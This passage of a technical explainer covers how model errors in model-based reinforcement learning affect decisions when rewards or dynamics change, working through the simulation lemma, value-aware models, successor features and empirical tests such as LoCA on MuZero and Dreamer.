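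The two sums differ in both their dynamics and their values. To separate these differences, add and subtract the average of the model's values over the real next states, $\sum_{s'}M(s'\mid s,a)\hat V^\pi(s')$. The bracket becomes

$$\sum_{s'}M(s'\mid s,a)\big[V^\pi(s')-\hat V^\pi(s')\big]+\varepsilon(s,a),$$

where

$$\varepsilon(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\big[M(s'\mid s,a)-\hat M(s'\mid s,a)\big]\hat V^\pi(s').$$

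The first part is the original value error again, one step later, in the states to which the real environment leads. Applying the same equation to it, over and over, leaves a sum of one-step errors $\varepsilon$ along the path that the policy really takes:

$$J_M(\pi)-J_{\hat M}(\pi)=\mathbb E_{\pi,M}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^{t+1}\varepsilon(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}d^{\pi}_M(s,a)\,\varepsilon(s,a)$$

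The last form needs $\gamma<1$. In it, $d^\pi_M(s,a)$ is the share of discounted time that the policy spends on each state and action under the real dynamics. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the full derivation. If the model's rewards are also wrong, the result also includes the average reward error over the same states and actions, multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$. *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) contains an exact identity with such a term.

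A model error therefore matters only if the policy really reaches the place where it occurs and the values of the wrongly predicted states don't cancel out. On the bridge, the landing model gets all three probabilities wrong, but $\varepsilon=0.9\times10+0.1\times0-1\times9=0$.

Most textbook versions of the lemma replace $\varepsilon$ with its largest possible size, which is half the range of the values times the total difference between the two sets of probabilities. For the landing model this gives $\tfrac12\times10\times2=10$, although the actual error is zero. This looser version needs no value function, but it ignores the cancellation that value-aware models depend on.

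The looser bounds can also understate the effect of a change of reward, because a new reward changes $\hat V^\pi$, and with it the effect of every error already in the model. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the tightest bound that depends only on the size of the errors. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, a model that misplaces 1% of the probability at every step can be wrong about a policy's value by about half of the largest possible value. If the dynamics are correct, a reward estimate that is off by 0.01 everywhere changes the value by at most 1% of that maximum. The second figure does not cover a change of reward in a model whose dynamics are already wrong.

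Such bounds also predict the typical error poorly. Timor and colleagues tested a bound with separate reward and dynamics terms on 525 simulated cases, all with deterministic dynamics. The bound held in every case, but the median overestimate was 29-fold on one benchmark and 286-fold on the other. The exact identity is more useful for judging a particular change.

### When the reward changes

For a fixed policy, a reward shift changes only the value function in $\varepsilon$. The real dynamics, the model and the visited states stay the same. We assume that the robot has learned the new rewards and recalculated its values with the old model.

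If all rewards halve, the far side is worth 5, the landing 4.5 and the safe road 3. The bridge's true value is $0.9\times5=4.5$, and the model also gives 4.5, so the robot still correctly takes the bridge.

Suppose instead that a toll cuts the value of the far side to 5 and changes nothing else. The bridge is now worth 4.5 and the road 6. The model still predicts the landing, so the robot still values the bridge at 9, takes it, and loses 1.5 on every trip. Training the value function further inside this model would not help, because the robot already has the correct values for the far side, the slip and the landing.

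A change elsewhere on the map can do the same damage. If the delivery from the ferry landing falls in value from 9 to 4, the bridge is still worth 9, but the model now assigns it 4. The robot therefore switches to the road and loses 3 per trip.

The general rule follows from the span property of Grimm and colleagues. Suppose a model is value equivalent for a policy $\pi$ and the functions $v_1,\dots,v_k$, and the agent knows the new rewards. The model is then certain to give the policy's new values correctly if they have the form

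$$V^\pi_{\text{new}}(s)=c+\sum_{i=1}^k a_i\,v_i(s)$$

for some constants $c$ and $a_i$. To choose well, the planner needs this for each policy that it compares. Halving the rewards multiplies the old values by 0.5. A payment of 1 to every robot that takes the bridge, wherever it ends up, adds a constant to the values of the outcomes, and the model absorbs that too. (A payment for every step is different if some routes take longer than others.) The toll changes the values of the far side, slip and landing from $(10,0,9)$ to $(5,0,9)$, which no multiple of the old values plus a constant can match.

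The rule guarantees which changes every value-equivalent model can absorb, but a particular model may absorb more. A model with the correct probabilities for the bridge would absorb any change in reward. Training on the values from before and after the toll would also have ruled out the landing.

Grimm and colleagues' proper value equivalence protects against fewer changes because it covers only each policy's own values. With known rewards, the guarantee still holds only if each policy's new values are a multiple of its old values, plus a constant. A uniform price change meets this condition, but most changes to the agent's goal do not.

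Some other kinds of learned prediction handle the toll easily. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, describe each reward as a weighted sum of features, $R=\phi^\top w$. The agent learns the discounted total of each feature that it can expect under a policy, $\psi^\pi(s,a)$, and obtains values from

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w.$$

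With one feature for reaching the far side and one for slipping, the bridge has $\psi=(0.9,0.1)$. The toll changes $w$ from $(10,0)$ to $(5,0)$, and the product becomes 4.5 without further learning. But the new reward has to be expressible in the features, and $\psi^\pi$ is specific to one policy. An agent that has stored several policies can take the action with the highest estimated value under any of them. If its estimates are exact, it does at least as well as the best stored policy, which may still be far from the best policy for the new reward. *Predictive representations* (2024) notes that this type of agent adapts slowly when a new reward calls for a new policy, while one that plans with a full model adapts quickly.

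At the other extreme, a model that reproduces the probabilities of whole trajectories works for every reward. Dann and colleagues consider this infeasible in large state spaces and wasteful for a model of limited size. The engineer therefore has to choose which rewards the model needs to handle.

### When the dynamics change

If the real dynamics change from $M$ to $M'$, the new dynamics enter the lemma in two places:

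$$J_{M'}(\pi)-J_{\hat M}(\pi)=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}d^\pi_{M'}(s,a)\sum_{s'}\big[M'(s'\mid s,a)-\hat M(s'\mid s,a)\big]\hat V^\pi(s')$$

The model's one-step errors change, and so does the time that the policy spends in each state.

Suppose the planks wear smooth and the probability of a slip rises to 0.5. The bridge is now worth 5, but the old model still gives 9, so the robot keeps crossing it and loses 1 per trip compared with taking the road. Both outcomes are in the data and their values are correct. If the model represents the far side and the slip separately, the engineer only has to re-estimate one probability. Bellman updates with the corrected model then lower the values of earlier states from which the robot would go on to the bridge. The landing model has no slip probability to adjust, so it has to learn to predict a different state worth 5, if one exists.

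The change in visited states can increase the effect of old errors on predicted value. Suppose that a slip did not end the episode and that the model overestimated the value of what follows by 2. This would add 0.2 to the bridge's predicted value at the old slip rate and 1 at the new rate, even though the model's predictions of what happens after a slip are no worse than before.

This also weakens guarantees based on coverage. Jiang points out that if the data covers a policy, an error measured on the data carries over to the states the policy visits. With the coefficient $C^\pi$ defined earlier, the average size of $\varepsilon$ on the policy's path is at most $C^\pi$ times its average size on the data. After a dynamics shift, the path depends on $M'$, so a coefficient calculated for the old dynamics no longer applies.

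Now suppose that the bridge collapses at its far end and always leads to a flooded area. This state is worth $-20$ and does not appear in the training data. The value network has to output something for it, and happens to output $+12$. The lemma doesn't cover this case directly, because it assumes that the agent has worked out the policy's exact values in the model. For a single undiscounted step scored with a value network $v$, the difference between the true and the predicted value is

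$$\sum_{s'}\big[M'(s'\mid s,a)-\hat M(s'\mid s,a)\big]v(s')+\sum_{s'}M'(s'\mid s,a)\big[V^\pi(s')-v(s')\big].$$

The first term comes from the model and equals $12-9=3$. The second comes from the value network and equals $-20-12=-32$. Correcting the model removes only the first term, which raises the predicted value of the bridge from 9 to 12 and makes the robot prefer the bridge more strongly.

| Model | Value of the flooded state | Predicted value of the bridge | Choice |
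|---|---|---|---|
| Old | +12 | 9 | Bridge |
| Corrected | +12 | 12 | Bridge |
| Old | −20 | 9 | Bridge |
| Corrected | −20 | −20 | Road |

Correcting the value alone does not help either, because the old model never predicts the flooded state. The robot needs both corrections to avoid a loss of 26 per trip. If the network had by luck output 5 instead of 12, correcting the model alone would have been enough.

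### From a wrong value to a wrong choice

A wrong value does no harm unless it changes what the agent does. If the probability of a slip rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the bridge is worth 7 and the old model overestimates it by 2, but the bridge is still the right choice and the robot still takes it. The choice becomes wrong only when the probability passes 0.4, where the bridge is worth the same as the road.

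Lobel and Parr give a general limit on the loss from planning with a wrong model. The loss is at most the model's value error for the truly best policy plus its value error for the policy the agent chooses. In the toll example, the model is right about the road and overestimates the bridge by 4.5, so the limit is 4.5. The actual loss is 1.5.

The model therefore has to be right about the alternatives as well as the current best policy. Dann and colleagues warn that a model trained only to match the best achievable value may give any other action an arbitrarily wrong value. Suppose the robot's model valued the safe road at 2 instead of 6. Nobody would notice while the bridge was worth 9, because the robot would choose the bridge either way. After the planks wore smooth, an engineer might correctly re-estimate the bridge at 5, but the robot would still take it because its model undervalues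 the road.

### Questions to ask about a proposed change

1. Do the rewards change, the dynamics, or both? If both change, the engineer has to evaluate them together. For example, if the slip probability rises to 0.5 while the far side rises in value to 14, the bridge is worth 7 and remains the right choice. There is less evidence to rely on here: according to *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026), researchers have evaluated several leading methods for transfer to new rewards only under fixed dynamics.

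2. Did the agent infer its reward from people's behaviour? If so, a dynamics shift can make the reward misleading as well. A person who regularly takes the bridge at the old slip rate must value the far side at more than 6.67, but the value could be 10 or 20. Once half of all crossings end in a slip, the first value favours the road and the second the bridge. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of assumptions about how people act, a reward learned under one set of dynamics need not give the right policies under another, even if the two are very similar.

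3. Which policy would be best after the change, and does the data cover it? A reward shift does not move a fixed policy, but the agent will normally respond with a new one. If that policy goes where there is no data, the engineer cannot estimate the one-step errors on its path. The policy that the old model would choose needs the same check, since the loss depends on both.

4. If only the reward changes, does the model average the new values correctly? The dynamics are the same, so the old log can answer this. The engineer calculates the new values with the model, averages them over the recorded next states and compares the result with the model's own prediction. After the toll, 1,000 logged crossings would give an average near 4.5, against a prediction of 9. The lemma uses the policy's values in the model, so the test does not require the true new values. If the two averages match for every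 state and action that the policy will meet, the model gives the right return for that policy.

5. If the dynamics change, does the data contain every new outcome? More frequent slips only require a better model, provided the model can represent the new odds. A flooded area also requires evidence about its value, which the old log cannot supply.

6. How often will the agent reach the affected states under the new dynamics? An overestimate of 4 on the bridge adds only 0.04 to the average predicted return if one trip in a hundred uses it. If the engineer can still collect data, Dann and colleagues offer a way to find the places where errors would accumulate: train a second policy whose reward is an estimate of the model's one-step error. In a simulated navigation task, their error estimate picked out a windy gap in a wall that the random training data had barely covered. This finds errors under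 the dynamics that exist when the data is collected, so it has to be repeated after a shift.

7. Is the remaining error large enough to reverse a choice? With the bridge at 9 and the road at 6, the agent can absorb any overestimate of the bridge below 3, as long as its value for the road is correct. If the road paid 8.9, a rise in the slip probability from 0.10 to 0.12 would already make the bridge the wrong choice, though the robot would lose only 0.1 per trip.

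## Testing the response to changed rewards

An engineer who cannot calculate a model's errors in advance can change the reward and observe how the agent responds. A useful test shows whether the agent can use what it learns about the new reward in one state to change its decisions in other states. Measuring how long the agent takes to relearn tells the engineer little, because an agent with no model also relearns if it can revisit every state.

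### The Local Change Adaptation test

Local Change Adaptation, or LoCA, is a test of this kind. Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, modelled it on experiments that neuroscientists use to detect planning in people and animals. The environment has two terminal states, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. Reaching either one ends the episode, and nothing else earns a reward. The test has three phases:

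1. T1 pays 4 and T2 pays 2. The agent trains from starting points all over the environment until it has learned the task.
2. The reward at T1 drops to 1. Every episode now starts close to T1, behind a one-way passage, so the agent discovers the lower reward but sees nothing of the rest of the environment.
3. The agent can again start anywhere. At regular intervals the tester pauses the learning, places the agent roughly midway between T1 and T2, and records how often it reaches T2 within a time limit.

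The dynamics stay the same. The first version was a grid 25 squares long and 4 wide, with $\gamma=0.97$. Since $0.97^{22}\approx0.51$, a reward twice as large justifies a detour of up to 22 steps. The best route therefore leads to T1 from almost every square before the reward cut and to T2 from almost every square afterwards.

The score is the LoCA regret. If $f_i$ is the share of test episodes that end at T2 in the $i$-th evaluation, and $\Delta$ is the number of training steps between evaluations, the regret is

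$$\sum_i (1-f_i)\,\Delta.$$

An agent that fully adapts to the changed rewards in phase 2 has a regret of 0. On the grid, an agent with a table of learned dynamics achieved this by recomputing all its values at every step. Its regret stayed at 0 when van Seijen and colleagues cut its learning rate to a tenth, or added irrelevant information that made the state space five times larger. Q-learning, which has no model, had a regret of about 39,500 steps, so the test distinguishes slow learning from a failure to plan.

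A value-aware model can in principle handle this change. The cut divides every value by four for a policy that always heads for T1, and changes nothing for one that always heads for T2. By the rule in the previous section, a model that gave correct values for both policies before the cut will still give them afterwards, once the agent knows the new reward. But MuZero's loss only trains the model to give correct values for the policy that produced its data, and by the end of phase 1 that policy goes mostly to T1.

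### MuZero, PlaNet and Dreamer

Van Seijen and colleagues tested MuZero on a version of Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb a hill. T1 was the hilltop, and T2 was the bottom of the valley at almost zero speed. An open-source version of MuZero had a regret of 2,240 steps with its best settings and up to 6,120 with others, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ), a standard model-free method. MuZero clearly reused some of what it had learned, since its regret was 15,210 steps when it learned the new task from scratch, but it had not found the new policy before phase 3.

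One possible explanation is the length of the task. The car needs 80 to 120 steps to reach either terminal state, and MuZero ran 50 simulations before each action. Each simulation extends the search by at most one step, so a search from the middle of the environment could not reach T1, where the reward was now lower. The search had to rely on the value function, which was last trained in that region when the reward at T1 was 4. Doubling the number of simulations made little difference.

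Van Seijen and colleagues suspected that MuZero's predictions depended too much on its old policy. They illustrated the problem on the grid with models that predict several steps ahead without taking the later actions as input. Such a model predicts what will happen if the agent keeps behaving as it did during training. A one-step model had a regret of 1,680 steps, while a five-step model had a regret of 34,770. The five-step model learned the new task faster than the one-step model when both started from scratch, but earlier training on the old task did not help it at all.

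Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified the test. They measured the agent's average return already in phase 2, from starting points throughout the environment, and compared it with the best possible return. An agent passes if it comes close to the best return in both of the first two phases. If it fails in phase 1, the test is inconclusive about its ability to adapt. Phase 3 became an optional control for whether the agent can learn the new task at all.

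Comparing agents only with each other can be misleading. In one of these experiments, Sarsa(λ) earned more in phase 2 than two agents with learned models, although all three failed. Sarsa(λ) kept going to T1 and collected a reward of 1 each time, while the other two wandered back and forth and usually earned nothing.

Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2 on images of a simulated two-joint arm with two targets. PlaNet is Dreamer's predecessor, and neither is value-aware. Both learned the original task and failed after the reward changed. Together with the earlier results, this led Wan and colleagues to identify four causes of failure:

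- **Values updated only where the agent is.** In phase 2 the agent corrects its values near T1 and leaves the others as they were. Wan and colleagues thought this partly explained MuZero's result, because MuZero calculates its training targets only for states on the paths it has taken.
- **Predictions tied to the old policy.** The multi-step models on the grid failed for this reason.
- **Old data that contradicts the new reward.** Both PlaNet and DreamerV2 train on a replay buffer, a store of past experience. When the buffer still held data from phase 1, DreamerV2 continued to overestimate the reward at T1.
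- **Forgetting.** When Wan and colleagues emptied the buffer at the change and refilled it with random episodes from the new phase, DreamerV2 learned the correct reward at T1 but lost its reward predictions for the rest of the environment.

The last two causes are hard to avoid together, because deleting old data to remove a false reward also erases true ones. An agent that trains only on a fixed dataset avoids the forgetting, but its engineer still has to relabel the old rewards.

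### Agents that passed

Wan and colleagues got one agent to pass on Mountain Car by using a linear model instead of neural networks. Each feature in the model responds to only a small region, so learning about T1 barely affected predictions elsewhere. The agent also had to plan from states it remembered visiting. The original version planned from artificial states and failed. The improved version also failed when neural networks replaced its linear functions, even with the best settings the researchers found.

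In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) got PlaNet, Dreamer and a neural-network version of Dyna to pass this test. Their agents first sort states into groups with similar rewards. Each group has its own part of the replay buffer and its own output for predicting reward. When an agent detects an unusual reward, it deletes the old data for that group and retrains only that group's output. This removes the outdated reward of 4 at T1 without affecting the reward of 2 at T2. The method needed about as much memory and time as the ordinary agent. A replay buffer with local forgetting also worked, but the agents adapted more slowly.

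This method suits LoCA particularly well because the environment has exactly three groups of states: T1, T2 and everything else. A reward that varied smoothly or changed in many places would be harder to divide up. Alver and colleagues also ran a version with noisy rewards in which the area around T1 became slippery in phase 2, and saw similar results. But the agent cannot leave that area, so slipping there mostly delays its arrival at T1 and hardly affects which way it should go from elsewhere. If the new dynamics did matter, an agent that freezes everything except one reward output could not learn them.

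MuZero was the only value-aware agent in these three studies. The studies show that deep agents with other kinds of model can pass LoCA, but they do not yet show that a value-aware agent can.

### Storing where a policy goes

Instead of a one-step model, an agent can store where a policy will take it and multiply that by whatever the rewards are now. The simplest version is the successor representation, a table $M^\pi(s,s^+)$ with the expected number of visits to state $s^+$ after starting in $s$, discounted like rewards. The value of a state is then

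$$V^\pi(s)=\sum_{s^+}M^\pi(s,s^+)\,R(s^+).$$

For the packing machine at normal speed, with $\gamma=0.5$, the table is:

| Starting state | Discounted periods running | Discounted periods jammed |
|---|---|---|
| Running | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Jammed | 0.8 | 1.2 |

If the reward is 10 for running and 0 for clearing a jam, the values are $1.6\times10=16$ and $0.8\times10=8$, as before. If the reward for clearing a jam changes to −5, the values become $16-0.4\times5=14$ and $8-1.2\times5=2$, with no further learning. But if wear raises the chance of a jam to 0.8, the table of visits is wrong. Under the original rewards, it still gives the running machine a value of 16, when the true value is 14.3. The agent has to learn the visits again.

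People show a similar asymmetry. In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) taught participants which sequences of states led to which rewards. They then changed either the rewards or the links between later states, without letting participants revisit the starting states. Participants revised their choice of starting state more readily after a change in reward than after a change in the links.

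Successor features, introduced in the previous section, extend the table to large environments by counting features instead of states. An agent can learn them by bootstrapping, with features in the place of rewards:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb E\big[\phi(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\psi^\pi(s',a')\big]$$

The value $Q^\pi(s,a)=\psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w$ is exact if the new reward is exactly $\phi^\top w$, the dynamics are unchanged and the agent has learned $\psi^\pi$ correctly. In practice, the agent fits $w$ to samples of the new reward by least squares. If the fitted reward is wrong by up to $\delta$ at each step, the value can be wrong by up to $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for $\delta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$.

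An exact value for one policy is not enough to pass LoCA. Take two features, one for arriving at T1 and one for arriving at T2, so that the cut changes $w$ from $(4,2)$ to $(1,2)$. Suppose the agent has stored only the policy that always heads for T1. The cut divides the value of every action by four, which leaves their order unchanged, and the agent still goes to T1. If it has also stored the policy that heads for T2, it can choose between the two in the way the previous section described:

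$$\arg\max_a\ \max_i\ \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^\top w$$

It then switches to T2 wherever that is better, without revisiting the states in between. Universal successor features replace the list of stored policies with a neural network that takes the reward weights as input and predicts the features of the policy suited to those weights. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this removes the search through stored policies but can make the learned features less accurate, especially for weights that were rare in training.

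Forward-backward representations avoid choosing the features in advance. Let $\rho(s)$ be the share of the data in state $s$. The agent learns two functions, $F$ and $B$, whose product gives the expected discounted visits to a state divided by its share of the data:

$$\frac{M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s^+)}{\rho(s^+)}=F(s,a,z)^\top B(s^+),\qquad \pi_z(s)=\arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^\top z$$

The vector $z$ stands for both a reward and the policy for it. When a new reward arrives, the agent averages $B$ over the data, weighted by the reward, and obtains the values directly:

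$$z_R=\sum_s\rho(s)\,B(s)\,R(s),\qquad Q^*_R(s,a)=F(s,a,z_R)^\top z_R$$

This works because multiplying the first equation by $\rho(s^+)R(s^+)$ and adding over all states gives the value of each action under the policy $\pi_{z_R}$. That policy always picks the action with the highest value, so it is optimal. The result is exact for every reward on states if the product is exact for every $z$ and the data includes every state. The product can always be made exact if the vectors are as long as the number of states. In a large environment the vectors have to be much shorter, so the representation loses some detail about where policies go.

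Neither successor features with stored policies nor forward-backward representations are clearly more accurate. Di Ventura and colleagues calculated the errors exactly on a grid of 104 squares and found that the methods had similar total errors from different sources. Successor features with stored policies lose accuracy when no stored policy suits the new reward or the features cannot express it. Forward-backward representations have no separate error for expressing the reward, but they have one because the product of the forward and backward representations is imperfect.

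Both methods also depend on which actions the data covers in each state. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, found that forward-backward representations overestimate the value of actions missing from the data, whatever the reward. In one example, he removed every leftward movement from a maze dataset and asked for policies to reach two targets. The remaining data was sufficient for both, but the standard method reached neither, while a conservative version reached both.

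Successor features and forward-backward representations predict long-run visits under particular policies instead of single steps, so they are not value-aware models. If one of them passes a reward test, that is little evidence about how MuZero would do. An engineer who expects rewards to change often but dynamics to stay stable may still prefer these methods.

### Varying rewards and dynamics together

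Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, extended the method to changes in the dynamics. They assume that the next-state probabilities are also a weighted sum, $M(s'\mid s,a)=\varphi(s,a,s')^\top p$. On a slippery floor, for example, the weights might be 0.8 for moving as intended and 0.2 for sliding sideways. The agent learns a matrix $\tau$ and calculates

$$Q=p^\top\tau(s,a,z,q)\,w,$$

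where $w$ and $p$ describe the new reward and dynamics, and $z$ and $q$ describe a reference task for which the agent has learned a policy. If $p$ and $q$ differ, the formula uses the new dynamics only for the first step and the reference dynamics after that. If they are equal, the value of the reference policy is exact, provided that $\tau$ is.

Nikulski and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the loss from acting on these values. The bound multiplies a difference in reward weights by $2/(1-\gamma)$ and a difference in dynamics by up to $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^3$. At $\gamma=0.99$, these factors are 200 and almost two million. In the worst case, a dynamics shift is therefore far more dangerous for this method than a change in reward weights, but such bounds usually far exceed the actual loss.

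Their experiment used a grid of three by four squares, with one blocked square, a terminal state worth $+1$ and another worth $-1$. Each step had a cost. The agent moved as intended with a set probability and otherwise slid to one side. They trained four agents:

- The full agent trained on four environments, combining step costs of 0.02 and 0.2 with probabilities of 0.65 and 0.95.
- An agent with universal successor features trained on the same four environments.
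- A rewards-only version of the full agent trained on both costs, with the probability fixed at 0.8.
- A dynamics-only version trained on both probabilities, with the cost fixed at 0.1.

They then tested the agents on 620 combinations of cost and probability, nearly all of them new, and gave each agent the true reward weights. The three versions of the new method also received the true dynamics weights. The table shows averages over five training runs.

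| Agent | Average error in action values | States with the best action |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 0.063 | 93.6% |
| Universal successor features | 0.131 | 86.7% |
| Trained on varied rewards only | 0.186 | 86.8% |
| Trained on varied dynamics only | 0.263 | 91.3% |

The full agent predicted values most accurately and chose the best action most often. The rewards-only agent predicted values well only when the probability was close to 0.8, and the dynamics-only agent only when the cost was close to 0.1. Of these two, the dynamics-only agent had the larger average error in its values but chose the best action more often. Unfamiliar rewards were therefore harder than unfamiliar dynamics when measured by value error, but easier when measured by choice of action.

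Much of this is due to the kind of reward change. The agent starts five moves from the $+1$ state, so raising the penalty per move from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the value of even a perfect run by about 0.5, before discounting. But it lowers the values of all available actions by similar amounts, so the best action often stays the same. The chance of slipping affects the choice of action more directly, because it determines whether a short route past the $-1$ state is worth the risk.

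A different range of step penalties might have given a different result. Nikulski and colleagues note that when the penalty exceeds 0.2, the best policy is to head for the nearest terminal state, even the one worth $-1$. Their test stopped at 0.2, just before the reward change would have altered behaviour most. The difference in accuracy is also small, since 4.5 percentage points amount to less than one of the nine squares on which the agent makes a choice. Neither measure shows how much reward the agent lost through wrong choices.

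Reward shifts can therefore be very easy for an agent that has stored the right features and policies and receives correct information about the new reward, but they are not always the easy case. The LoCA agents received no such information. They had to discover the change in one small part of the environment and revise their values everywhere else, and most failed even though the dynamics had not changed.

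### How fast reward and dynamics errors fall

One argument for the claim is that a reward function may be simpler to learn than the dynamics. Timor and colleagues compared the two in an artificial environment with 12 numbers in its state and 4 in its action. Fixed random neural networks determined both the next state and the reward. They trained separate networks to imitate each of these on 2,000 to 200,000 samples, with 100 runs at each size, and fitted the squared errors with power laws:

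$$\text{dynamics error}\approx0.34\,N^{-0.11},\qquad \text{reward error}\approx90.4\,N^{-0.96}$$

Over this range the dynamics error fell from about 0.15 to 0.09, while the reward error fell from about 0.06 to 0.0007. According to these fits, halving the reward error takes about twice as much data, and halving the dynamics error takes about 500 times as much.

The comparison favours the reward. One explanation, from Timor and colleagues, is that a reward is a single number, whereas the dynamics model had to predict 12. Another likely reason is that the true dynamics ended in a tanh function, which squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1, but the network that modelled them did not. The reward network had the same form as the true reward apart from a constant factor, so it could in principle match the true reward exactly. The exponents could be much closer in an environment with simple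 dynamics and a complicated reward.

A value-aware model also doesn't have to predict all 12 numbers, so its errors may fall at a different rate. Even a correct reward model does not guarantee a good response. The training and test samples in this experiment came from the same distribution, while in phase 2 of LoCA all the new data comes from the area around T1. DreamerV2 with an emptied buffer learned the new reward there but still failed, because it no longer predicted that T2 was worth 2.

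## Testing the response to changed dynamics

When the dynamics change, the best response is often something the agent has rarely done before. The model then has to predict the results of unfamiliar actions, and an engineer can test this ability before the environment changes.

### MuZero's model away from its own policy

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) reports testing MuZero in this way in three deterministic environments. The researchers trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a moving cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander), and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They saved copies of each agent at different stages of training.

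For a state at time $t$ and a sequence of $h$ actions, they compared the rewards $u$ that the environment gives with the rewards $r$ that the model predicts:

$$\Big|\sum_{k=1}^{h}\gamma^{k-1}\big(u_{t+k}-r_t^k\big)\Big|$$

The sum stops after $h$ steps and leaves out the value function, so a wrong value function cannot affect it. The score for a whole policy is the absolute value of the average difference over the action sequences that the policy would produce, so errors in opposite directions can cancel.

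For the agent's own policy, the errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew as the horizon lengthened to 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout, even though training had unrolled the model for that many steps. MuZero's model was therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that produced its data.

He and colleagues then scored every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two environments. In all three, the model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take. The pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the policy became more deterministic.

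Some of those sequences would never come from a sensible policy. In a more realistic test, each saved copy of the model evaluated the policies that the same agent had followed at other stages of training. Every model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. This effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because different policies earn similar rewards over only five steps. After a dynamics shift, an agent faces much the same problem as those early agents, because it has to recognise a better policy that it has never used.

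The last test concerned planning. MuZero's search leans on its policy network, whose output He and colleagues call the policy prior. At each point in the search it tries the action with the highest score

$$Q(z,a)+c\,\pi(a\mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)},$$

where $z$ is the hidden state, $Q$ is the action's estimated value so far, $N$ counts how often the search has tried each action, $\pi$ is the policy prior and $c$ is a factor that grows slowly with the number of tries. The search gives little attention to an action with a low prior probability unless its estimated value is high.

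To test the model without this guidance, they gave all actions the same prior probability. They also replaced the value network with random rollouts in the model, and ran the same search with the true dynamics for comparison. In Cart Pole, unguided search with the learned model worked to some extent but did much worse than with the true dynamics. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely. When they restored the prior, search with the learned model did better than the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

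In Cart Pole, the model's errors were smaller on action sequences searched with the policy prior than on those searched without it. The prior thus keeps the search where the model is accurate, which is useful as long as the old behaviour remains good. After the dynamics change, it can hold the agent back. For example, a MuZero-style delivery robot would still search mostly along the bridge after its planks had worn smooth. But removing the prior would expose the search to the model's errors on other action sequences.

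These tests understate how well the complete agent plays. With its value network, MuZero did substantially better with search than without it throughout training, though part of that gain may come from the value network rather than the model. The results also apply only to plain MuZero, and variants with an auxiliary loss may have more accurate models.

### MuZero in new mazes

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained MuZero agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of Minipacman, a simplified Pac-Man, and tested them in mazes of a different type. A new maze changes where a move leads, but the agent can see the walls, so the change is milder than a hidden one such as lower friction.

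More search with the learned model improved performance very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, but performance dropped sharply beyond that. Hamrick and colleagues then replaced the learned model with the game's real simulator, keeping MuZero's value function and policy prior unchanged. This helped somewhat more, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes. But the scores levelled off well below what an agent could reach by training directly on the new mazes, and they began to fall at 3,125 simulations.

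A perfect model was therefore not enough, because the value function and the prior still came from the old mazes. The robot at the collapsed bridge had the same problem with its value network.

### Hidden rules

Larger tests of changed dynamics have used other kinds of model. *TAPE* (Pan, 2026) is a benchmark in which only the dynamics change. The environment is a row of 32 cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step the agent flips one cell, and then all cells update simultaneously under a rule that determines each cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each pattern, so there are $2^8=256$ possible rules. The agent has 32 steps to turn every cell to 0. It does not observe the rule, which varies between episodes in training, and the test uses 30 rules that did not appear in training.

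One agent follows the design of DreamerV3, a version of Dreamer, so it is not value-aware and does not search when it acts. It reached the goal in 6.2% of episodes under the training rules and in 3.6% under the new ones. A planner that knew the true rule succeeded in 18.7%. At every step it tried 512 random sequences of eight actions and took the first action of the best one.

The learned model's one-step error was 0.12 under the training rules and 0.15 under the new ones. Its error grew about fourfold by the sixteenth step of a rollout. Pan considers the low success rate consistent with errors building up this way, but other parts of the results make the cause less certain.

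The success rates of agents without a model fell about as much. The best of these agents, a version of the Q-learning method DQN, dropped from 8.2% to 5.6%, the same 2.6 points as the Dreamer-style agent. The Dreamer-style agent's proportional loss was larger, at 42% of its successes compared with 32% for the DQN agent. The new rules may also be harder, since 22 of the 30 are chaotic, meaning they produce irregular patterns.

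The 18.7% reference figure is also uncertain. In a separate run with one episode on each of the 30 new rules, the planner with the true rule succeeded only twice, and never under a chaotic rule. Two successes in 30 are compatible with a true success rate of about 1% to 22%. The gap between the learned model and the true dynamics on these rules could therefore be much smaller than 15 points.

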